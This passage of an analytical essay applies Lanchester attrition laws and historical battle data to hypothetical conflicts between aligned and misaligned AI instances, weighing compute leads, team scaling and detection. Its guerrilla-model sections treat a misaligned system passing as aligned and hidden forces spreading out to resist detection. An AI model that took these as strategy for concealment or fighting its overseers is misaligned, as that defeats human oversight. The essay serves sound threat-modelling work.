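The test's weak point is its assumption about effectiveness. If the larger armies also tended to be better armed, they would lose fewer men for that reason alone, and the difference would look like an effect of their numbers. Comparing different days of one battle helps, because the armies are the same, but the force ratio may then change too little to show a trend. The test also has to allow for battles in which the two sides follow different laws, as when only one is hidden.

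The pace of losses can distinguish duels from unaimed fire, but the exchange ratio can't, since it stays constant in both. In duels along a fixed front, both sides lose units at a steady rate until one runs out, while under unaimed fire the losses slow down as targets become scarce. Simulated fights between AI agents would suit both tests, because an experimenter could change the number of agents on each side without changing their effectiveness.

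## What a lead in compute is worth under each law

The size exponent, n, determines how much a lead in compute is worth. If every instance needs the same amount of hardware, the force ratio r is the larger side's compute share divided by the smaller side's. The smaller side must then be r^n times as effective as the larger side to draw.

| Law | n | Effectiveness the smaller side needs at 60:40 | Survivors, 600 against 400 | Effectiveness the smaller side needs at 90:10 | Survivors, 900 against 100 |
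|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 2 | 2.25 times | 447 | 81 times | 894 |
| Linear | 1 | 1.5 times | 200 | 9 times | 800 |
| Logarithmic | 0 | the same | no winner | the same | no winner |

When both sides are equally effective, the survivors belong to the larger side. The difference between the laws in what a lead is worth is far greater for a large lead than for a small one. A side with 51 per cent of the compute is stronger by about 4 per cent under the linear law and 8 per cent under the square law, and an opponent a tenth more effective would overcome either advantage.

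The same formula gives the share of compute an aligned side would need against more effective opponents. If each misaligned instance were four times as effective as an aligned one, the aligned side would need 67 per cent of the compute to draw under the square law and 80 per cent under the linear law. Under the logarithmic law, no share would be enough.

### More instances or better ones

A side can also give each instance more compute and run fewer of them. Suppose it divides its compute C equally among N instances, and the effectiveness of each is (C/N)^s. If doubling an instance's compute doubles its effectiveness, s is 1. If doubling its effectiveness takes four times the compute, s is 1/2. The side's fighting strength is then

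(C/N)^s × N^n = C^s × N^(n−s)

More instances make the side stronger when s is less than n, and weaker when s is greater than n. If extra compute only makes an instance faster, and effectiveness rises in proportion to speed, s is 1. Strength under the square law is then C × N, which favors many slow instances over a few fast ones. Under the linear law it is C, however the side divides its hardware. Under the logarithmic law it is C/N, so the side is strongest when it runs as few instances as possible.

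A lead in compute is also worth less to a side that cannot use it to run more instances. If both sides run the same number of instances and the aligned side gives each of its own 1.5 times the compute, its lead in strength is a ratio of 1.5^s. If s is 1, this ratio is 1.5 even under the square law, where using the same compute to run 1.5 times as many instances would give 2.25.

Extra compute might also make an instance harder to remove, for example by letting it notice an attack sooner. If the enemy's effectiveness against it falls in proportion to (C/N)^t, the side's strength becomes C^(s+t) × N^(n−s−t). With s and t both equal to 1, the number of instances makes no difference under the square law, for the same reason that MacKay could count an army in sections of ten without changing the winner. Under the linear law, a few strong instances would beat many weak ones. But t could also be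 negative, because an instance that runs across many chips and stops when any of them fails is easier to knock out than one that runs on a few.

Recent experiments give a rough idea of s. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how much more AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks) can do with more tokens. It measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person would take to do it. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of cyber tasks that the best models could complete 80 per cent of the time from about 2 hours to 14. If effectiveness is proportional to task length, a sevenfold gain from 20 times the compute puts s at about 0.65. AISI also found that the compute an agent needs rises roughly in proportion to the time a person would take, which would put s nearer 1.

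Success rates on a fixed set of tasks point to much lower values. On its cyber tasks, AISI found that each doubling of the token limit added about the same number of percentage points, so the proportional gain shrinks as the budget grows. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) compared attack with defence by giving agents 39 hacking challenges and 31 questions about past intrusions, to be answered from security logs. DeepSeek v4 Flash, an inexpensive model, solved 76.1 per cent of the hacking challenges with a limit of $0.80 per challenge and 86.4 per cent with a limit of $2.10. On the investigations, doubling its limit from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score only from 73.0 to 73.9 per cent.

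Those results imply an s of about 0.13 for attack and 0.02 for defence. Both are probably too low, because a model that already solves three-quarters of the tasks has little room to improve. But the gap between them suggests that a defender loses less than an attacker by spreading its compute thinly.

Either side can divide its compute among only so many attempts before each has too little to succeed. AISI's practice attack The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. A side with 300 million tokens could make ten attempts at 30 million each, but a hundred attempts at 3 million each would probably all fail.

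*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared one long attempt with several short ones that used the same total number of tokens. Splitting the tokens worked best on self-contained medical and academic questions, and worst on tasks where the agent had to keep building on its own changes to a computer system or codebase. Attacking a network is much more like the second kind of task, so even under the square law a cyber attacker should add instances only while each still has enough compute to finish the job.

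### Compute owned and compute engaged

The table of leads assumes that both sides commit all their compute to the fight. If a side with 90 per cent of the world's compute commits only a tenth of it, it fields 90 units against the other side's 100. The other side then wins, with 44 units left under the square law and 10 under the linear law.

Under both the square and the linear law, if the two sides are equally effective and the smaller side commits all its compute, the larger side must commit more than 1/r of its own to win, where r is the ratio of the larger side's compute to the smaller's. This threshold is one-ninth at a 90:10 split and two-thirds at 60:40. AI 2027 projects that a leading company will run its superintelligent instances on 6 per cent of its compute, which is below both thresholds.

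Compute held in reserve still helps if it can join the fight in time. In the 90:10 example, under the square law, a second batch of 90 units would beat the 44 survivors and have 79 left, with 720 more in reserve. The smaller side's best chance is to finish the first fight and do lasting damage, perhaps by taking over machines, before the second batch arrives.

Some of the compute outside the fight may also help the units in it. In MacKay's model of support troops, a force of N units sends P of them to fight and keeps the rest in support. The effectiveness of each fighting unit is proportional to the ratio of support units to fighting units, raised to the power κ. Under the square law, the force is strongest when P is (1 − κ/2) × N. For example, one headquarters company for every three fighting companies is the best split if κ is 1/2, so that 10 per cent more support makes each fighting unit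 about 5 per cent more effective.

For 600 instances, that would mean 450 in the fight and 150 in support, perhaps looking for flaws that the others could use. Under the linear law, the best number to have in the fight is (1 − κ/n) × N with n equal to 1, so the same κ would put 300 in the fight and 300 in support. Numbers in the fight matter less under the linear law, so a side does better by moving more instances into support to improve quality. Nobody knows what κ would be for AI systems, but engaging every instance would probably be a mistake.

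### Whether copies add up as soldiers do

A copy of an AI model may add less than a soldier does, both to its side's attack and to the number of targets the enemy has to defeat.

One reason is that they tend to fail at the same things. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measured this with an "effective team size", the number of independent agents that a team is worth. If ρ is the correlation between two agents' answers, a team of N is worth

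N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

which can never exceed 1/ρ. They gave teams of up to 30 copies of a model difficult mathematics and science questions, and let the copies read each other's answers and revise their own. Thirty copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, were worth about 1.2 independent agents on multiple-choice questions and 1.8 on arithmetic problems. Copies that reviewed only their own answers to the arithmetic problems were worth about 6. Mixing three families of models raised the limits for debating teams to between 1.8 and 2.9.

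Larger differences between models don't always help much. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models. When models got a question wrong, on average 87 per cent of them chose the same wrong answer. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but a majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent.

An attacker, however, needs only one instance to find a way in, and can usually tell when it has succeeded. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) tested 13 small open models on tasks where one success is enough and on tasks where the agents' answers are combined. On school mathematics problems, a single agent that had to answer immediately was right 34.3 per cent of the time, and at least one agent in a team of 30 was right 54.4 per cent of the time. That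 is a real gain, though 30 independent agents would almost always have included one with the right answer. Voting gained almost nothing. When the teams averaged rough numerical estimates, their error fell by only about 6 per cent, because the copies shared most of it. Extra copies should therefore be worth more to an attacker searching for a flaw than to a defender who has to judge whether a program is malicious.

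Working together also uses up compute. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with teams given the same total compute, across 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. The best teams did 80.8 per cent better than a single agent at financial analysis, where agents could research different parts of a question at once. The worst teams did 70 per cent worse at planning in Minecraft, where each step depends on the last. In one Minecraft task, only one of the three agents did necessary work, while the others looked up a recipe that was available instantly and checked an inventory that all three could see. Across all tasks, the average gain from using a team was about zero.

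Teams do no better in other comparisons at equal compute. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, tested questions that require several linked facts, and one agent matched or beat five kinds of team at every budget except the smallest. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, audited nine published studies and found 123 comparisons in which a team had beaten a single quick answer from one model. In 53 of them, the team's advantage disappeared when the single model could answer several times and choose among its answers by vote. Many of the reported gains from teamwork seem to have come from using more compute.

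A side with more hardware can add agents without taking compute from the ones it has, and adding agents this way does help. In *Agensh*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) had teams of agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, rebuild five large programs from scratch within six hours. The rebuilt programs passed an average of 19.3 per cent of tests with one agent, 20.7 with 8, 26.5 with 32 and 28.8 with 128. They tried 1,024 agents only on the document converter pandoc, where the score rose from 33.9 per cent with one agent to 55.1 with 1,024.

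For an attrition law, the speed of the work matters more than the final score. On pandoc, 8 agents needed 90 minutes to pass 30 per cent of the tests, 32 needed an hour and 128 needed half an hour. Sixteen times as many agents worked three times as fast, so speed was roughly proportional to the number of agents to the power 0.4. This estimate is crude because it comes from one program, measured every half hour.

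If attacks under aimed fire scaled in the same way, p in Bracken's equations would be 0.4 instead of 1, and the size exponent would be 1.4. A 60:40 lead in compute would be worth as much as a 1.8-fold advantage in effectiveness, down from 2.25-fold, and a 90:10 lead would be worth as much as a 22-fold advantage, down from 81-fold. Even if extra copies added nothing to the attack, the exponent would still be 1, because the enemy would have to remove them one at a time.

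The power of 0.4 depends on how AI systems organise their work. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes experiments at the coding company Cursor in which twenty agents claimed tasks in a shared file, which each had to lock before changing. They spent most of their time waiting and got through about as much work as two or three agents would have. When Cursor divided agents into planners, who created tasks, and workers, who carried them out, hundreds could work on the same program at once.

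Better organisation could outweigh a lead in compute. Suppose individual instances on both sides are equally effective, but the aligned side's total output grows with its numbers to the power 0.4 and the misaligned side's to the power 0.6. In a fight between 600 aligned and 400 misaligned instances, the misaligned side would win with about 223 left.

Shared weaknesses can also reduce the protection that numbers give. An attack that works on one copy of a model may work on many others, especially if they run on the same software. If each successful attack removed a fixed fraction of the enemy's copies instead of a single copy, a larger force would lose more copies to every hit. In Bracken's equations, q would rise from 0 to 1, and the size exponent would fall from 1.4 to 0.4. A 60:40 lead would then be equivalent to being only 1.2 times as effective, and a 90:10 lead to being 2.4 times as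 effective.

The best use of compute would also change. With s at about 0.65, a side should still prefer more instances to better ones if the exponent is 1.4. If the exponent is 0.4, it should prefer better instances, and it would have good reason to run several separately developed models so that one flaw could not disable them all.

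## Tests on land battles: Iwo Jima, the Ardennes and Kursk

The size exponent for AI systems is guesswork, but analysts have tried to measure it for land battles. They usually pick a law, search for the effectiveness values that bring its predictions closest to the records, and check how well they fit. Most measure the fit with R², the share of the variation in the data that a model accounts for. A perfect fit has an R² of 1, and a model that does no better than predicting the average every time has 0.

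### Iwo Jima, with daily numbers for one side

J. H. Engel made the first such test with daily figures in 1954, using the battle of Iwo Jima. American forces landed on the Japanese island on 19 February 1945 with 54,000 troops and added another 19,000 within a week. Nearly all of the 21,500 Japanese defenders fought to the death. Stymfal (2022), in *Revisiting Engel's Verification of Lanchester's Square Law Using Battle of Iwo Jima*, notes that this was a rare battle in which the fighting was continuous and neither side switched between attack and defence.

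Engel had American casualties for every day of the battle, but Japanese numbers only for the beginning and the end. He worked in three steps:

- He added up the American troops present on each day and divided the total Japanese losses by that sum. This gave an American effectiveness of 0.0106, so 1,000 Americans removed about 11 Japanese a day.
- He used that figure to calculate how many Japanese were left on each day.
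- He divided the American losses by the sum of those calculated Japanese numbers, which gave a Japanese effectiveness of 0.0544.

On these figures, a Japanese soldier in a cave or bunker was about five times as effective as an American. That was less than half the 11.5 times that the square law would have required for a draw if all 73,000 Americans had been ashore from the start.

Engel compared his curve with the recorded American numbers by eye and judged the fit good. Stymfal calculated its R² as 0.994, then tried thousands of other effectiveness values under each law. The best square-law fit also had an R² of 0.994, compared with 0.941 for the logarithmic law and 0.903 for the linear law. With the powers in Bracken's equations free to vary, the best fit had p = 1.05 and q = 0, almost exactly the square law.

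This is a weak test of the square law, even though the result appears to favor it clearly. Stymfal found a wide range of other values of p and q with an R² above 0.99. Nobody has daily figures for the Japanese, so their daily numbers in each model could be whatever made it fit the American curve, as long as they began at 21,500 and ended near zero. Stymfal expects real daily figures to change the results drastically.

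Stymfal's test was also easy because the models had to match the number of American troops in action. The 19,000 reinforcements caused the largest changes in that number, and every model included them as an input. Hartley (1990), in *Confirming the Lanchestrian Linear-Logarithmic Model of Attrition*, judged the models by casualties instead. The square law's R² was then only 0.48, close to the 0.41 for a law between the linear and the logarithmic.

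Stymfal's version of R² is also lenient. The program fits a straight line between the predicted and recorded numbers, so a model's score doesn't drop when its predictions are too low throughout, as those of the best linear-law curve were.

Iwo Jima did not meet the square law's assumptions. The front was so narrow in the first days that extra American troops would have had no room to fight, and the defenders were dug in where attackers could not easily see them. The square law fit the data anyway, which suggests that the test does not distinguish well between the laws. Stymfal also calculated how effective the Japanese must have been each day if the square law held, and the result varied widely from day to day.

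The square law did worse in Korea. Hartley and Helmbold (1995), in *Validating Lanchester's square law and other attrition models*, tested it on the Inchon–Seoul campaign of 1950. The data did not fit one version of the law with effectiveness held constant throughout. According to Dinges (2001), in *Exploring the Validation of Lanchester Equations for the Battle of Kursk*, the data fitted better as three separate battles of six or seven days each. Hartley and Helmbold concluded that the law was neither proved nor disproved.

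### The Ardennes and Kursk, with daily numbers for both sides

Better data became available in 1989, in a database of daily strengths and losses on both sides of the Ardennes campaign. Bracken used 10 of its 33 days and found that the linear law fitted best. He combined soldiers, tanks, armoured carriers and guns into one measure of strength, with a weight for each type, and added a factor for which side was attacking.

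Other analysts reached different conclusions about the same campaign. Fricker's *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (1998) used data from every day of the campaign, included aircraft sorties, and found that neither the linear nor the square law fitted. Stymfal gives Fricker's best values as 0 for p and 3 for q, so that a side's losses grew with the cube of its own numbers and did not depend on the enemy's. The size exponent would then be −2, and a lead in numbers would shrink as the fight went on. Hartley also used the whole campaign and found a mixture of the linear and logarithmic laws.

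Lucas and Turkes (2004), in *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes*, explain why the answers differ so much. Many combinations of values fit about equally badly, so a small change in how an analyst handles the data can greatly change which values fit best. They conclude that the choice of basic law doesn't matter, because with the right values of effectiveness all the laws give about the same result, but this is true only for the battle that supplied the values. Two laws that give similar results for the Ardennes can still give very different estimates of how much advantage a 90:10 lead provides.

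The other large set of daily data comes from Kursk, where the Germans attacked a bulge in the Soviet front in July 1943. It covers the southern part of the battle for 15 days, and analysts usually drop the first day because the fighting had barely begun. Dinges separated the units that were fighting from those that were only present. On 12 July, the day of the tank battle at Prokhorovka, the Soviets had 434,000 men in all their combat units and the Germans had 299,000. In the units that fought that day, the Soviets had 253,000 men and the Germans had 263,000.

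Dinges's correlations gave tentative support to a different law depending on which units were counted: the square law for all units, the logarithmic law for units in contact with the enemy, and the linear law for units that were fighting.

Pincombe, Pincombe and Pearce (2010), in *Putting the art before the force*, bring together the R² values from these studies of both battles:

| Data | Square | Linear | Logarithmic |
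|---|---|---|---|
| Ardennes, soldiers only | below 0.1 | below 0.1 | below 0.1 |
| Ardennes, soldiers and weapons combined | about 0.3 | about 0.3 | about 0.3 |
| Kursk, all combat units | about 0.1 | about 0.1 | about 0.1 |
| Kursk, fighting units only | 0.289 | 0.622 | 0.535 |
| Kursk, in four phases | about 0.8 | about 0.8 | about 0.8 |

The fourth row is the best evidence for the linear law in any large modern battle. It comes from Lucas and Dinges, and Dinges's earlier thesis has almost the same values. The weights for different weapons made little difference. Dinges's best fit gave every weapon a weight of 1, so a tank counted the same as a soldier.

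The result in the last row undermines the one in the fourth. Lucas and Dinges divided the battle into four phases, according to whether the Germans were attacking prepared defences, attacking hasty ones, holding off a counterattack or withdrawing. All three laws then did equally well. So did a model that ignored the size of both armies and predicted the average losses of each phase for every day in it. Some improvement was inevitable, because using a separate value for each side in each phase gives eight free parameters to fit 28 daily losses. But once the model accounted for the kind of fighting, including the number of men involved made no improvement that the test could detect.

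### Losses that run against the square law

Pincombe and colleagues applied the exchange-ratio test to Kursk. Under the square law, the Soviets should have lost fewer men per German loss on days when they had more men relative to the Germans, but they lost more. The correlation between the ratio of losses and the ratio of forces was 0.70, whereas the square law predicts a negative correlation and the linear law predicts none.

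Dinges's figures for fighting units show the pattern. On 17 July the Soviets had one man fighting for every four Germans and lost about 0.9 men for each German lost. On 12 July the two sides were nearly equal in number, and the Soviets lost 7 men for each German.

Those two days differed in more than numbers, since the Soviets were counterattacking on 12 July and the battle was dying down by the 17th. But the Soviets' relative losses also rose with their relative numbers while the Germans were still attacking. On 5 July the Soviets had 0.34 men fighting per German and lost 1.4 men for each German lost. By 10 July the figures were 0.83 and 4.4. This rise in losses may also have another cause, because the Germans had by then broken through some of the prepared defences, which would have made the remaining defenders easier to hit.

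A companion paper, *A simple battle model with explanatory power* (Pincombe, Pincombe and Pearce, 2010), tested whether the data followed the logarithmic law exactly or only leaned towards it. It compared the fraction of men each side lost. Under the logarithmic law, the ratio of these fractions should not depend on the ratio of forces, and the correlation between the two ratios was 0.04.

The number of enemies very probably affected losses. One explanation for why the tests might not show this, which Pincombe and colleagues take from L. R. Speight, is that commanders plan for the threat they expect. If one side sends more men to part of the front, the other tends to do so too, and the daily numbers of the two armies at Kursk had a correlation of 0.6. A side's own numbers are then a fair guide to the enemy's. Even if losses depended only on the enemy's numbers, a statistical test might attribute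 some of the effect to the side's own numbers, and so favour the logarithmic law.

Pincombe and colleagues accept that commanders matched their forces, but doubt that this explains the result. If enemy numbers were the real cause of losses, they should predict losses better than a side's own numbers do, but at Kursk they predicted them worse. Using ratios also reduces the problem of the two sides' numbers rising and falling together. It does not remove another problem their paper raises, which is that commanders send more men when they expect heavy losses. The records then show large forces with heavy losses even though the size of the force did not cause them.

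The tonnage of small-arms ammunition that the Germans used each day, multiplied by the number of Soviet soldiers, had a correlation of 0.89 with Soviet losses. The linear law would predict this if tonnage stood for the number of shooters, but from the fourth day on, tonnage had no relation to the number of German soldiers. If AI systems behaved in the same way, the number of attacks they launched would be a better guide to the enemy's losses than the number of instances they had running.

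### Patterns across hundreds of battles

A single battle offers a narrow range of force ratios, so some analysts have compared many battles instead. Osipov got his exponent of 3/2 this way. According to Pincombe and colleagues, he kept the square law for smaller battles and used 3/2 for larger ones. In the larger battles, a side's losses seemed to grow with the square root of its own size, which corresponds to p = 1 and q = 1/2 in Bracken's form.

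Robert Helmbold, who later helped to translate Osipov, collected much more data. With the attacker as A and the defender as B, he calculated for each battle the ratio

(A₀² − A²) / (B₀² − B²)

Under the square law this equals β/α, the defender's effectiveness divided by the attacker's, so there is no reason for it to change with the force ratio. Helmbold found that it rose steadily as the attacker's lead in numbers grew. He kept the square law and concluded that effectiveness must depend on the force ratio, because a very large force gets diminishing returns from its extra men.

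In *Historical Support for a Mixed Law Lanchestrian Attrition Model*, Hartley and Kruse (1989) read the same pattern as evidence for a different law. On logarithmic scales, a graph of Helmbold's ratio against the force ratio should have a slope of 0 under the square law, 1 under the linear law and 2 under the logarithmic law, so the size exponent is 2 minus the slope. Two of Helmbold's collections, of 92 and 83 land battles, had slopes of 1.3 and 1.7.

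Hartley then extended the work to more than 850 battles between 280 BC and 1973, a few of them in the air, and settled on a slope of 1.35. He found much the same slope for small and large battles and for different periods. He estimated the powers in Bracken's equations at about 0.40 for the enemy's numbers (p) and 0.75 for a side's own (q). These give a size exponent of 0.65, so numbers would count for less than under any of Lanchester's own laws. A 60:40 lead would be worth as much as a 1.3-fold advantage in effectiveness, and a 90:10 lead as much as a 4.2-fold one.

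Hartley's data give only the starting and final numbers for almost every battle, so the result has another possible explanation. If armies tend to give up after losing a certain fraction of their men, whatever the army's size, losses would be proportional to a side's own numbers, and the slope would be 2 even if the square law held throughout the fighting. Hartley considered rules of this kind about when battles start and stop. He thought the spread of the data fitted an attrition law better, but wanted daily figures from many battles before treating the matter as settled.

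Comparing battles raises a further problem, which Helmbold named the "constant fallacy". A test that uses one pair of values for effectiveness in every battle assumes that a soldier at Austerlitz and a soldier at Kursk put enemies out of action at the same rate. Helmbold criticised two earlier studies for this. Hartley replied that he estimated only the exponents and let effectiveness differ from battle to battle. Hartley and Kruse tested this defence on simulated battles and found that moderate random differences in effectiveness did not, on average, shift the slope.

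The defence works only if effectiveness is unrelated to the force ratio, which Hartley and Kruse acknowledge is an assumption. There is good reason to doubt it, because generals can send more men against stronger positions. Suppose that the square law holds exactly, and that attackers outnumber defenders two to one when the defenders' position makes them twice as effective, and three to one when it makes them three times as effective. Both sides then lose men at the same rate in every battle, the slope comes out at 1, and an analyst would wrongly report the linear law. The slope could take yet another value if attackers responded more strongly than this to weak defences and less strongly to strong ones. So an exponent of 0.65 may reflect how generals choose their battles as much as how forces inflict losses on each other.

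Numbers do not do well as a guide to victory either. The Dupuy Institute's *The Lanchester Equations and Historical Warfare* (2018), which presents Janice Fain's study of 60 engagements in the Second World War, found that force ratios were poor predictors of success in both of the data sets it examined. Helmbold had more luck with an "advantage parameter", which compares the proportions of their men that the two sides lose:

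v = ln [ (1 − (A/A₀)²) / (1 − (B/B₀)²) ]

A negative value of v favours the attacker. If the attacker loses 10 per cent of its men and the defender loses 20 per cent, v is about −0.64. In Hartley's collection, attackers with values near that won about 80 per cent of the time, and those with v near 1 won 18 per cent. But nobody can calculate v until the losses are known, so it can be used to identify the winner of a past battle but not to forecast a future one. Comparing v directly with the force ratio would therefore put the force ratio at an unfair disadvantage.

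### Whether whole battles hide the law

Defenders of Lanchester's laws reply that these tests wrongly treat a large battle as one fight when it consists of many small ones. The Dupuy Institute's study cites an earlier analyst, D. Willard, as saying that some of these small fights may follow one law and some another. Hartley and Kruse accept that single engagements may follow the square or linear law even though their totals do not. On this view, an R² for the whole of Kursk is weak evidence about what happens when one company fights another.

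Perry makes this case most fully, arguing that an analyst should keep dividing a battle into smaller ones until the law's assumptions hold in each, calculate the results, and start the next round with the survivors. Most users have instead applied the equations to the whole battle and added terms when the equations failed. In Perry's model, crowding and the limited range of weapons prevent a large force from using all its strength, which produces the rising pattern that Helmbold found.

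Bracken gives a reason why total losses could follow a different law from the individual fights. If the larger army seldom has more men where the fighting occurs, its extra men do not help it there, and its total losses should follow the linear law. For example, 600 units might face 400 in a series of fights between 20 and 20, while the rest wait elsewhere. Each fight could follow the square law perfectly, but the larger army would have no numerical advantage in any of them.

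This reply can explain the linear-law result at Kursk better than the logarithmic one. In their companion paper, Pincombe and colleagues modelled each army as a set of small groups and added up the losses from all their skirmishes. The total losses followed a logarithmic pattern only when the skirmishes themselves did, not when they followed the square or linear law. Artillery could produce logarithmic skirmishes, since a shell does more damage where there are more men to hit. But Pincombe and colleagues think artillery would have needed to cause about 90 per cent of casualties, and in the Second World War it caused perhaps 60 per cent.

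Their argument is weaker when the skirmishes follow a mixture of laws, because the model then makes no clear prediction in most cases. It also assumes that daily changes in effectiveness are unrelated to the sizes of the armies, which commanders' planning puts in doubt. The defenders can still reply that the square law holds only in engagements small enough to meet its assumptions, but then a commander who knows only the total size of each side cannot use it to predict who will win. Nor could the law be used to predict the winner of a conflict between AI systems from a 60:40 split of compute alone.

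## When one side is hidden or defending: guerrilla equations and air combat

The laws described so far give both sides the same kind of equation. S. J. Deitchman's *A Lanchester Model of Guerrilla Warfare* (1962) gives each side a different kind, because guerrillas can see the soldiers on a road but the soldiers cannot tell guerrillas from villagers. A misaligned AI system that passed as aligned would have much the same advantage, at least until somebody identified it.

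### A hidden force against a visible one

Let B be the hidden side and A the visible one. B uses aimed fire, as under the square law, while A has to search, as under the linear law for unaimed fire:

dA/dt = −βB

dB/dt = −αAB

Dividing one equation by the other removes time and cancels B, which leaves αA dA = β dB. Adding up the losses since the start shows that

αA²/2 − βB

stays constant. A therefore wins if αA₀²/2 is greater than βB₀. A's numbers count twice, as under the square law, because extra units do more searching and also spread the enemy's fire. B's numbers count only once, because every extra hidden unit is also one more target for the searchers to stumble on.

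Suppose 400 misaligned instances are hidden, each removes 0.1 aligned instances per interval (β = 0.1), and α is 0.0001. B's side of the comparison is 0.1 × 400, or 40. With 600 aligned instances, A's side is 0.0001 × 600²/2, or 18, so A loses after destroying only 180 of the misaligned instances. It would need about 894 instances to win.

A struggles partly because it starts slowly. With 400 targets to find, each aligned instance removes 0.04 opponents per interval, less than half the rate of a hidden instance. If A could keep up that rate, 632 instances would be enough for a draw. But the rate falls as A removes targets, because the remaining ones are harder to find.

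In Deitchman's model, unlike under the square and linear laws, the winner depends on the total number of units as well as the ratio between the sides. If the space to search is the same size as before, 6,000 visible units beat 4,000 hidden ones, by 1,800 to 400. If the space is also ten times larger, α falls to a tenth and the visible units lose again. So knowing α, β and that compute is split 60:40 would not be enough to predict the winner.

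*Analytic Modeling of Insurgencies* (Kress, 2014) interprets α as the effectiveness A's units would have against visible targets, divided by the size of the population in which the enemy hides. If A's units would match the enemy's effectiveness of 0.1 in the open but have to search a population of 1,000, α is 0.0001. A then needs 447 units to defeat 100 hidden ones, and 89 to defeat 4. The ratio it needs rises as the hidden force shrinks, from 2.2 to 1 against 400 units to 22 to 1 against 4. This fits Deitchman's observation that governments which had recently held off guerrillas had heavily outnumbered them. He thought better weapons and tactics could help the government, but that those ratios would be extremely difficult to reduce.

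If both sides have to search for their targets, the linear law applies again. *Lanchester Theory and the Fate of Armed Revolts* (2011) uses an adapted version in which government and rebels both operate in populated areas, and each side's gains depend on its own strength and the other side's visibility. A large attacker still struggles to suppress a small, scattered defender, but neither side can aim at visible targets while the other has to search.

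### What better detection is worth

In the running example, the 600 aligned instances would win if α were above about 0.00022 instead of 0.0001. To win, the aligned side needs either about 50 per cent more instances or detection about 2.2 times as good. The number of instances it needs is inversely proportional to the square root of α, so halving that number requires detection four times as good.

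Kaplan, Kress and Szechtman (2009), in *Confronting Entrenched Insurgents*, put intelligence into the equations explicitly. They multiply the government's rate of success by the probability that a shot is aimed at a real insurgent. If that probability is always 1, the model becomes the square law, and if it equals the insurgents' share of the population, the model becomes Deitchman's. Most cases would lie between the two. Suppose both sides have an effectiveness of 0.1, some of A's attacks follow a reliable tip and always find a target, and the rest fall at random on a population of 1,000. A then needs these numbers to defeat 400 hidden units:

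| Share of A's attacks that follow a reliable tip | Units A needs |
|---|---|
| None | 894 |
| 10 per cent | 716 |
| 25 per cent | 605 |
| 50 per cent | 504 |
| All | 400 |

Increasing the share of good tips helps most when the share is low. Raising it from zero to 10% saves 178 units, while raising it from 50% to 100% saves 104. Tips matter most late in the fight, when few targets remain and a random attack would almost never find one.

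Kaplan and colleagues were thinking of the 2006 war in Lebanon, where Israeli forces outnumbered Hezbollah by almost ten to one and could destroy what they found, but could not find most of the fighters hidden in villages and small towns. In the paper's game between a government and insurgents, the insurgents gather in a single stronghold if the government has perfect intelligence. When its intelligence is poor, they do better to spread out so that the government needs as many soldiers as possible.

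Deitchman's model shows why. If 400 hidden units split evenly between two populations of 1,000, A needs 632 units in each place, or about 1,265 in all, to win both fights at once. If A can fight in one place and then the other, 894 are still enough. The searching side should keep its forces together. A's 600 units destroy 180 opponents before they lose, but 300 destroy only 45, so two waves of 300 would destroy half as many as one wave of 600. Slavík and Švígler call this the mixed combat model and find that their all-or-nothing rule for dividing an attacking force among battlefields also holds for it.

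### The cost of hitting the wrong target

In Deitchman's equations, a wasted attack only loses time, but an attack on the wrong target can also do harm. *Attrition Modeling in the Presence of Decoys* (Gaver and Jacobs, 1997) models peacekeepers who face armed fighters mixed with civilians. The fighters can aim, while the peacekeepers check whoever they come across and sometimes misidentify them. If there are as many civilians as fighters and the peacekeepers cannot tell them apart, the peacekeepers are at most half as effective as they would be against fighters alone, and they kill civilians as readily as fighters.

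Checking civilians takes time, so hidden fighters keep some advantage even against peacekeepers with perfect judgement. In one example, 100 fighters hide among 50 civilians, both sides are equally effective, and the first side to lose 15 per cent of its force is defeated. Peacekeepers who never make a mistake lose with 120 people and win with 130. If they recognise only four out of five of the fighters they meet, they lose with 130 and win with 140.

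Mistakes may also help the enemy recruit. Kress describes a model in which civilian casualties turn people against the government and bring new fighters to the insurgents. Under what he considers reasonable assumptions, a government with imperfect information can contain an insurgency but never wipe it out. This result depends on the flow of recruits. If the aligned side shut down one of its own AI systems by mistake, it would lose that instance, but the misaligned side would gain nothing comparable to new recruits.

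### Four air wars

Lanchester expected air combat to follow the square law. Horwood, MacKay and Price (2014), in *Concentration and Asymmetry in Air Combat*, tested this on data from four wars. For the Battle of Britain and the Pacific war, they worked out how each side's losses grew with the number of sorties (flights by single aircraft), using a separate size exponent for each side.

When the exponents differ, the side with the lower one has its effectiveness multiplied by the ratio of the exponents. In Deitchman's model, the exponents are 2 for the visible side and 1 for the hidden side, so the ratio is 2, which explains the division by 2 in the condition for winning. Horwood and colleagues call this a "defender's advantage", although Deitchman's guerrillas were the attackers. In both cases, one side can keep some of its force out of the enemy's sight or reach.

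| War | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Battle of Britain, 1940 | Daily totals | Exponents of 0.8 for the Royal Air Force (RAF) and 1.3 for the Luftwaffe |
| Pacific, 1942–45 | A mixture of single engagements and totals | Exponents of 1.3 for the US and 0.9 for Japan |
| Korea | Monthly totals | No support for the square law |
| Vietnam, January 1965 to July 1967 | 239 single encounters | North Vietnamese losses rose with numbers, but American losses showed no clear relation to them |

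The Battle of Britain figures give the RAF a bonus of about 1.6 and suggest that it gained little from flying more aircraft at once, since its exponent is below 1. The ratio of the two sides' sorties accounted for less than 5 per cent of the variation in the ratio of their losses, whereas under the square law the two ratios should move together. Combining many fights into daily totals tends to push both exponents towards 1, so the real difference between the sides was probably larger.

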